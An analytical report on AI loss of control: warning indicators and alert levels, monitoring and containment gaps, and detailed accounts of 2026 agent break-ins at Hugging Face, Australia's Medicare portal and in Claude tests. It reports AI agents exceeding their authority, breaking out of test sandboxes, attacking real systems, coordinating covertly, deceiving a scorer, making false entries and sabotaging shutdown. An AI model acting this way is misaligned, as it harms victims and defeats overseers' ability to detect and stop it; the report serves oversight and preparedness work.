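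Late data can be just as dangerous. Suppose a robot travels at two metres a second and needs two metres to brake, and a worker steps into the aisle 15 metres ahead of it. Normally, the camera image reaches the supervisor after half a second, she takes two seconds to react, and her command takes another half second to reach the robot. The robot covers six metres in those three seconds and two more while braking, so it stops after eight metres, before it reaches the worker.

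Then the company adds more cameras, which crowd the network, and the pictures arrive eight seconds late. The robot now needs 23 metres to stop. It reaches the worker after seven and a half seconds, half a second before the worker appears on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor is alert, every picture is accurate, and the robot would obey her at once. She has still lost control, because nothing she does can prevent the injury.

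AI developers face a similar delay. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring their coding agents after a session has ended. A warning may therefore come after engineers have added the agent's code to the company's software.

These cases conflict with Stix and colleagues' view in the Playbook that a loss of control is implausible unless an AI system is misaligned or malfunctions. In the crowded network, the AI does what its designers intended, and the danger comes from how the parts interact. Similarly, the Patriot battery's software in 2003 applied very broad criteria that its designers had given it. A company that looked only for faults in its AI would miss both dangers.

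A misaligned system could exploit the same weakness deliberately. Barrett and colleagues also imagine a case in which the message-reading agent can predict which of its decisions people will check, and behaves well only in those. To the controllers, this may look much like an accidental reporting error, because the feedback indicates no problem in either case.

The company can therefore reduce several dangers at once by not relying on the scheduler for information. Engineers could inspect a few robots each week to see which software they are actually running. A sensor on each robot could stop it whenever something is in its path, without waiting for the scheduler, the network or the supervisor.

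## Warning signs and alert levels

Officials who want to know whether AI systems across a country are slipping from control have to rely on scattered, partial evidence, whereas engineers can directly check which software a warehouse's robots are running. Intelligence services have long had the same problem with foreign armies, which they monitor using a method called indications and warning. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed applying this method to AI. The proposal's seven indicators give officials and engineers a common vocabulary, but people applying its alert levels must still make most of the hard decisions themselves.

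### From troop build-ups to AI behaviour

American analysts developed a method called indications and warning early in the Cold War to warn of missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of equipment. Analysts list indicators, which guide what intelligence officers collect. Evidence that an indicator has occurred is called an indication, and one or more indications can trigger a response that officials have already prepared. For example, a power company that fears a cyberattack might list attempts to log in with former employees' passwords as an indicator, and plan to cut remote access to its control rooms if it saw a wave of them.

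The method suits armies because preparing an invasion is expensive. A general builds field hospitals near a border deliberately, so they are evidence of his intentions. A chatbot can deceive somebody at no cost, and may do so thousands of times without anything worse following. Several of the institute's indicators are also instances of the misbehaviour rather than preparations for it, so they may give less warning than a column of fuel lorries gives of an invasion.

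The institute drew up its list after four closed meetings between April and October 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts. It limited the work to general-purpose AI, mainly language models and the agents built on them, and left out AGI.

### The seven indicators

| Indicator | What the AI system does | A case the institute cited in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned | In an experiment, Claude 3 Opus rewrote its instructions to protect its existing goals |
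| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control | Models learned to target vulnerable users, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or leaving out facts | A coding assistant deleted a live database, then invented more than 4,000 user records |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
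| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or human help beyond its limits | None of the eleven cases carries this label |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training | A game-playing agent trained to collect coins at the right-hand end of a level ran past coins placed elsewhere |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually behaves less well after release | A 2023 study found changes in ChatGPT over time |

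The evidence is strongest where researchers could change one thing and watch the result. When they moved the coin, the game-playing agent still ran to the right, which showed that it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to collect coins. The institute's other example of goal misgeneralisation is weaker. A study found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files, but a model trained on flawed human code may write flawed code without pursuing a different goal.

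There is also experimental evidence of shutdown resistance, though its meaning is less clear. Palisade Research, which ran the trials with o3, found that some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism less often when told plainly that shutdown took priority. This suggests that the behaviour came partly from confusion about which instruction mattered more. But some sabotage continued, and operators need a stop button to work whatever the reason for the resistance. The institute also counts models that leave things out of their written reasoning as self-preserving, but an incomplete explanation does not show that a model is protecting itself.

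Stix and colleagues used the deleted database as their example of a Deviation. The institute reads the case as deception, self-preservation and scheming, because the assistant invented records and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. From this, the institute infers that the assistant expected people to intervene and tried to prevent them. Another possible explanation is that software trained to complete tasks produced plausible records and a wrong answer about recovery, without any plan to hide anything. Testers could see more of the motive in an older case, in which GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, reasoned that it should not reveal what it was, and claimed to have poor eyesight.

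As evidence of drift, the institute relies on a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI had updated the models in between, so the differences do not show that a model's behaviour deteriorates through use.

### Newer evidence

The missing examples of resource acquisition soon appeared. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) applied the list to Anthropic's published tests of a new model. Earlier versions of the model had searched for passwords and other credentials, raised their own permissions and reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately restricted. Anthropic wrote that the final version was greatly improved, but that reckless and deceptive behaviour had not completely disappeared. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 later provided examples outside a developer's own systems.

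The same tests produced mixed results on scheming. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model did not begin sabotage when given an ordinary research task. When testers gave it a record of work in which sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models, and mostly in secret. An ordinary user is unlikely to supply such a record, but an agent working for days could create one through its own mistakes.

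The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for evidence from everyday use. It collected more than 183,000 conversations that users had posted publicly and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026 (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026, *Signals in the Noise*). The monthly number of incidents was 4.9 times as high at the end of that period as at the beginning. This gives analysts more cases to examine, but it does not show that any given system became five times as likely to scheme, because more people may have been using agents, and people tend to post conversations that alarm them.

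### Levels 0 to 5

The institute modelled its alert levels on public warning systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels. Most levels have several conditions, often joined with "and/or".

| Level | Main conditions | What an analyst must judge before choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications, even in research | Whether anyone has looked hard enough |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Whether the behaviour really matches an indicator |
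| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator | Whether the system was in real use or still in a test |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or indications becoming more frequent or sophisticated | How many incidents make a pattern |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety measures | Whether people can still reverse what is happening |
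| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale | Whether corrections have failed or need more time |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma, who co-wrote the scheme, explains that it depends on whether people can, in theory, reverse the situation. At Level 3 they still can, and at Level 4 they may start to lose that ability. But the listed conditions for Level 4 do not measure reversibility. An AI system could meet them by concealing a mistake and causing measurable harm, yet still be easy to switch off.

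The deleted database can be rated at different levels depending on the criterion used. As an isolated incident in real use, it belongs at Level 2. But the institute found three indicators in it, along with concealment and harm, which are conditions for Level 4. The institute also says people contained it quickly, which by Verma's explanation puts it no higher than Level 3.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three reports of agent misbehaviour from that summer Level 2, although it matches one of them to three indicators. Investigators later found that agents in another of the cases had erased evidence of their work, according to The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*.

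One problem is that some criteria for the levels describe the state of the world, such as "widespread" incidents, while others describe a single event, such as three indicators in one case. If use of AI agents grew tenfold and each agent remained as likely to misbehave, incidents would also grow about tenfold, and the world could move from Level 2 to Level 3 without any system becoming less safe. That might be the right warning for an emergency service, which has to cope with the total number of incidents, but an engineer deciding whether to release a model needs that model's incident rate.

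The scheme also lacks the prepared response that completes the military method. It does not specify what a government should do at each level or who should declare one, though the institute promised mitigation strategies in later publications. The institute also acknowledges that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in use on a large scale and may act faster than people can respond. A warning at Level 4 could therefore come too late to prevent the harm.

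### The institute's two exercises

The Institute for Security and Technology held its first tabletop exercise on 8 April 2025, alongside a technology conference in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the scenario. Participants played the Chinese government and American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a report that China might have discovered AGI.

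The teams struggled to verify the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and coordinate with one another. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every scenario.

Unlike RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, this one had players act for China, which is an advantage. But outsiders cannot learn much from this because the institute has not published the Chinese team's decisions, the number of players or a comparison between groups. It has said only that the second exercise, in June 2025, also concerned an urgent loss of control at a leading laboratory.

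The institute first concluded only that the exercises had revealed a gap in knowledge and perception. In August 2026 it made the stronger claim that the exercises had shown monitoring and response to lag well behind what AI models can do. The players' difficulties support the claim about response but not the one about monitoring, because the organisers had invented the machine.

### Why most alarms may be false

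Even a well-chosen indicator can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a government watches 10,000 AI systems and that 1 per cent of them, or 100, are slipping from control. An indicator that flags 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the other 9,900 would raise 90 real alarms and 990 false ones. Only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real.

In general, if a share *b* of systems is slipping, the alarm detects a share *d* of those and sounds for a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are real is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

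| Invented case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Only 1 system in 1,000 is slipping | 9 | 999 | 1% |
| Half the systems that would have set off the alarm behave well because they recognise the test | 45 | 990 | 4% |
| The alarm sounds for 1 per cent of sound systems instead of 10 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| A second, independent check with the same accuracy follows every alarm | 81 | 99 | 45% |

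An official who shut down every system that set off the original alarm would stop eleven sound systems for each one that was slipping out of control. After a few weeks, hospitals and companies would probably start ignoring the alarm. An official who ignored it would miss 90 real cases. A second check is usually better than either extreme, if the first response causes little disruption and can be reversed, such as suspending an agent's access to money while an engineer looks at it.

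The second check helps only if it is independent of the first. Two alarms that both rely on an agent's own account of its work tend to be wrong at the same time, like the altimeters of the same make in the medicine company's drones. The second check also misses another nine slipping systems in the example.

Real warning schemes are worse off than this because nobody knows the true values of *b*, *d* or *f* for AI. The institute suggests that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should compel governments to act. That argument concerns how much to invest in preparation and does not help an analyst judge how far to trust a particular alarm.

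### Watching from outside the laboratories

Bollinger and colleagues looked for signs of uncontrolled AI that people outside AI companies could see. They interviewed 14 specialists in intelligence, cybersecurity and AI safety, and listed 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave. They rated two as both feasible to collect and highly valuable. One is users' records of manipulative or disobedient AI. The other is output that does not fit the task, because the agent either did far more than anyone asked or used great sophistication for a trivial purpose.

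The second sign illustrates the false-alarm problem. An agent that rewrites a whole program when asked to correct one line may be acquiring control it should not have, or it may be overdoing the task. Bollinger and colleagues cite an Amazon coding agent that was assigned a routine repair in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt a live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. They describe the agent as working as designed, so a monitor that checked only for hidden goals would have missed the problem.

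Network traffic may offer a better view of the most capable agents. These agents usually have to send each step of their reasoning through a few large cloud providers, which could notice if an agent suddenly used far more computing power or connected from unexpected places. Outsiders see only some of this traffic, so governments would need the providers' cooperation to see the rest. An agent running on its owner's computer would not appear in this traffic. Bollinger and colleagues have not tested their methods against a confirmed loss of control and regard them as a foundation for further research.

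### RAND's preparedness study

Somani and colleagues warned in July 2025 that governments were poorly placed to notice a loss of control. They found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to one or on the best warning signs. Detection relied on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little checking by independent evaluators. People could also modify open-source models and use them where nobody monitored them.

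The tests had a further weakness, because a model may behave differently in them than in ordinary use. In experiments published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025, models often noted in their reasoning that they were being tested for alignment, and this awareness reduced their covert behaviour. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Anthropic's Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. This was most common in the scenarios closest to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown, so a clean result in those scenarios is weak evidence of safety.

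Somani and colleagues made proposals in three areas:

- **Reporting.** Governments should consider making developers report AI risks and incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and track large computing resources.
- **Escalation.** Developers should decide in advance who must act when a warning appears, rehearse these procedures, and coordinate with governments at home and abroad.
- **Containment.** Developers should prepare fast, flexible ways to restrict a system, and they and others should advance research into better ones. Governments should strengthen security to protect AI models from theft.

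Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues also think that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, because their designers did not have such an adversary in mind.

### What governments have adopted

Incident reporting has advanced furthest. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also requires reports of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. *Emergency Response Measures for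 Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a guide to security emergencies in generative AI services that a Chinese national standards committee issued in September 2025.

These rules often require a report too late for it to serve as a warning. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that under both the EU's AI Act and SB 53, developers mostly have to report only after harm has occurred. SB 53, for example, would require a developer to report the theft of a model's files only if the theft led to death, injury or property damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, which the developer must report even without confirmed harm. This exception is close to the institute's indicator of scheming and is probably the closest either law comes to requiring an early warning.

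Gomez and colleagues also tested their own rules for international escalation on ten incidents, some of them variations on real cases. The rules call for immediate escalation if a developer loses control, whether or not anyone has been hurt. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Five incidents reached the top category. A case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent received only a lower-level alert, and a case of military AI targeting was discarded because existing regulations exclude military systems. A defence ministry would need its own reporting scheme to learn from such a case.

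There is still no agreed threshold for an emergency. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* lists loss of control among the areas where poor definitions keep escalation rules from working as intended. Vague wording leaves developers unsure when to report, but precise numbers can exclude serious events. For instance, SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, and an AI agent could escape from its operators without causing either.

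Coordination and containment have made partial progress. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Google DeepMind updated its safety rules in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with operators' attempts to direct, change or stop them. But written rules do not show how quickly a company could contain a real system. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises in which governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share, and international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis.

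Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, a distinction that neither RAND's recommendations nor the alert levels make. In the second kind, no containment plan would help once the incident began, so governments would have to limit in advance what an AI system could reach and damage.

### The missing physical signs

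All seven of the institute's indicators describe the behaviour of software. To detect unauthorised resource acquisition, for example, the institute suggests looking for unusual network connections, permission requests and data transfers. It does not list physical signs such as robots that ignore stop commands, faults across a fleet after an update, or operators who override their machines less and less. Such signs are also absent from the main findings and recommendations of Somani and colleagues and from the 12 traces that Bollinger and colleagues list. Yet the attack in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise begins with vehicles, drones, robots and utilities.

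The gap comes from how researchers framed the subject. Both the institute and RAND deal with general-purpose AI, and most published experiments involve language models, which are easy to test thousands of times. Companies that run robots keep their own fault records and may treat a failure as a product safety issue. The cause of a physical warning sign is also hard to identify, since a drone that fails to land may have a misaligned controller or a broken radio. Such signs are therefore poor evidence of misalignment, but they are still good evidence that people are losing control.

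A company can measure ignored stop commands by recording how often its machines obey within the normal time. If weak radio signals normally cause two landing orders in a thousand to fail, a rise to twenty deserves investigation. The company would need a separate tracker to confirm landings, since it could not rely on a misaligned agent's reports.

Faults from an update are easiest to recognise when the manufacturer updates some machines before others. If the first 10,000 robots to be updated start failing and the rest do not, the update is the likely cause. If every robot receives it on the same night, there may be no warning before the whole fleet stops at once, as the robotaxis did in Wuhan for reasons that nobody had explained.

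A falling override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose an ambulance service's dispatchers used to reject 8 in every 100 of their software's recommendations and now reject 1. The software may have improved, or the dispatchers may have stopped checking it. Their managers could find out by planting 50 wrong recommendations in a simulation. If the dispatchers caught 45, they would still be exercising judgement. Catching only 10 would mean they had lost most of their control, even if no ambulance had yet gone to the wrong address.

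This last sign has no single event to report, so incident rules tend to miss it. Gomez and colleagues propose an approach from banking for such gradual harms, in which a firm sets a normal range and raises an alarm when a rate changes abnormally. Bollinger and colleagues argue that monitors should also watch how people respond to an agent, because operators may check its work less as it proves useful.

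One company would still see only its own machines. Two drone operators using the same faulty model of altimeter might each dismiss a few bad landings that would look alarming together. They have little reason to share such records if a regulator or competitor might use the records against them. International aviation rules reduce that problem by requiring investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. A regulator could extend the same protection to companies that report that a robot ignored an order to stop.

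## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

The AI agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 entered servers, websites and databases. None is known to have affected a robot, a vehicle or a physical plant. The break-ins are still the best test so far of planners' assumptions about loss of control, because the developers and an outside investigator have published detailed accounts of several of them. In the largest case, OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any time, but the people able to do so did not realise how serious the warning signs were.

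### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent gets software with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what its models could do, but meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

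Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal service that supplied them with software, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

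The agents got in using login details exposed on the internet and previously unknown software flaws. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to controlling much larger parts of Hugging Face's network. OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data sets.

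The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. The agents also developed rules for putting a job on hold or vetoing it, but they sometimes ignored these rules and got in one another's way.

### What the agents seemed to want

Many of the test's tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

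The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the flaws. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore looked for ways to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the software worked. OpenAI's version, however, checked only the flag, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

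METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring software, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. METR concluded that deceiving the scorer mattered more than stealing answers, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. The evidence is too weak to settle the disagreement because an AI model classified the motives and METR had no time to check the classifications closely.

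Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but few stopped. One hesitated to run unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued. With a human in the loop, a person would have had to give that approval.

METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person about the misbehaviour, and none in which an agent told anyone. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had made false entries, mainly as small tests of ways to deceive the scorer. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, though some described harmful changes to Hugging Face's systems in innocent-sounding terms.

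METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. There was too much material for them to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that its reports to them were deliberately false but could not rule it out. The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives, because the investigators could trace nearly all of a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them.

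### Two months of missed warnings

The first known note from one agent to others dates from 12 May, when an agent in training asked for a missing file. OpenAI had several chances to understand what was happening before the attack:

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what the messages meant |
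| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4 July | Overloaded the software service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out |
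| 17 July | Were already trying to get further into OpenAI's own network | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Left login details that Hugging Face recognised | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running at all |

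OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

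OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but did not find and shut down another version from the same family until 29 July.

OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but had not used it on this test. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

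### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to the AI Incident Database. It got past repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

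OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about the breach on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) adds that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likewise said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

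Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) also reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries within the Australian government.

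The damage was slight compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but the incident is more troubling because of the task the agent had been given. OpenAI had told the ExploitGym agents to hack something, whereas this agent was supposed to be looking up statistics.

### Four incidents with Claude

The news about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported three incidents in July, then found a fourth in August. In all four, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve a hidden flag. An error in the set-up, which an outside company had built, had left the internet connection open.

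Anthropic assessed the incidents in September:

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. It ran on 15 real computers, and Claude used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
- **An internal research model** broke into a company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
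- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it could not abort its task.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now saw two kinds of misalignment. The models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were reckless in pursuing their task.

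The best evidence for this comes from experiments with the Mythos 5 record. Researchers restarted the model partway through it and changed what the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same computer output without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to recognise it as real. The model's reasoning also led one of Anthropic's newer monitors to conclude that nothing harmful was happening.

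The internal model's decision to stop is only partly reassuring, because the model continued the attack in most reruns. In a simulated version of another test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models attacked only after correctly describing the test as a simulation.

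After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It saw no sign that any of the Claude models had worked with other agents or tried to hide their actions. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

### Where the planners were right and wrong

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players spend a week not knowing whether a country or a rogue AI agent has attacked them. By contrast, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that AI agents had attacked the company, but the company did not know which model the agents used or who was running them. A government advising the company that day could not have ruled out a hostile state.

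The two companies identified the source of the attack on 20 July, a week after it ended, when they compared records and found the same stolen login details. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by Claude only by searching its own records. The two victims it had contacted by the end of July had not noticed them. Developers' records may therefore be more useful for attribution than the tracing tools that RAND's players wanted. The US and China could share such information through their planned channel for AI incidents, but only once a developer knows that its own agents are involved.

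OpenAI's agents kept running on OpenAI's computers and spread messages, tools and access, whereas planners had also imagined rogue agents copying themselves around the world. Staying on OpenAI's computers made the agents easier to stop, but one agent's discovery could still reach hundreds of others within hours. Because most were copies of one model, they also tended to make the same choice. Of the 533 agents already on the message board some hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. This resembles a common-mode failure, except that the agents shared a disposition rather than a faulty part.

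The British scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" from 2023 matches the agents' motives most closely, because its agents are single-minded and have no hidden aims. In that scenario, the danger comes from open-source agents in public hands, but the agents in the 2026 break-ins belonged to leading developers.

OpenAI had about six weeks between its team's first observation and the attack, much longer than planners of fast-moving crises usually assume. But it had no rule requiring a decision after such an observation. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had recommended that developers settle in advance who must act on a warning. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

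Notification times varied even within one company. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but did not tell Australia until twelve weeks after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for some of that time. Anthropic told the first three victims within days of finding the incidents, but the earliest had happened in April. A reporting deadline does little good until someone detects the breach.

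RAND's players worried most about how to switch machines off. Switching them off was the easier part for OpenAI because it could end its agents' runs from one place, and Hugging Face could cancel the stolen login details. Both measures would have been less effective against agents running on unidentified computers.

The players were right that defenders would need their own AI. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days. But safeguards in the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Having such a model ready before an attack looks like a no-regret measure for any organisation that runs important networks.

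No government appears to have held an exercise based on these events, though the July timeline would suit one well. One team could receive only what Hugging Face knew on 13 July and another only what OpenAI knew, and the organisers could time how long the teams took to share their information.

### The incidents on the alert levels

The levels below are based on the Institute for Security and Technology's published conditions and Verma's test of whether people can still reverse the situation. The institute did not assign the levels itself.

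| Incident | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 3 | Several indicators in one system and a pattern going back to May, but people could still shut the agents out |
| Medicare portal | 2 | An isolated breach of a live government system |
| Each of the four Claude incidents | 2 | One model pursuing one task, with harm outside the test |
| The four Claude incidents together | 3 | Similar recklessness in several models |

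The Hugging Face attack also meets several of the listed conditions for Level 4, including measurable harm and at least three indicators in one case. An analyst who ignored reversibility would rate it Level 4. On 16 July, however, nobody could have rated it correctly, because Hugging Face knew about the harm but not which system had caused it, and OpenAI had not connected the system's records to the harm.

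### Loss of control or failed containment

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was mainly a containment failure and that long-established security basics still determine the outcome. He drew the same lesson from Anthropic's July disclosure. Considerable evidence supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing hacking ability with safeguards turned off. OpenAI had set impossible tasks and given supposedly isolated agents a service they could all write to. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, its model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly sealed off.

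Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that many recognised as outside their task. In another case, no barrier failed. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Medicare agent was not taking a hacking test.

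For eleven days in July, OpenAI did not limit what its agents were doing, and it cannot undo the copying of private data. It could have stopped the agents but did not know that it needed to, like the warehouse supervisor with 600 green lights on her screen. OpenAI describes the episode as a "warning shot" showing that today's models make such incidents possible, but does not call it a loss of control.

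The label "loss of control" fits these incidents if a person who could stop a system, but does not know that she needs to, has lost control of it. For planning purposes she has, because the harm happens either way. The Hugging Face attack is therefore best described as a temporary loss of control that poor containment made possible and misalignment made harmful. The Claude incidents were smaller cases of the same kind. Too little is public about who was supervising the Medicare agent to classify that breach with confidence. By Apollo Research's measure, all of these incidents would almost certainly be Deviations, since nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1.4 billion.

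### The official responses

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until nearly seven weeks after the notice.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's own timeline gives some support to the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and had decided against stopping the test in June. However, the agents relied on flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. A ruling against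 OpenAI would give other developers a financial reason to act on early warnings.

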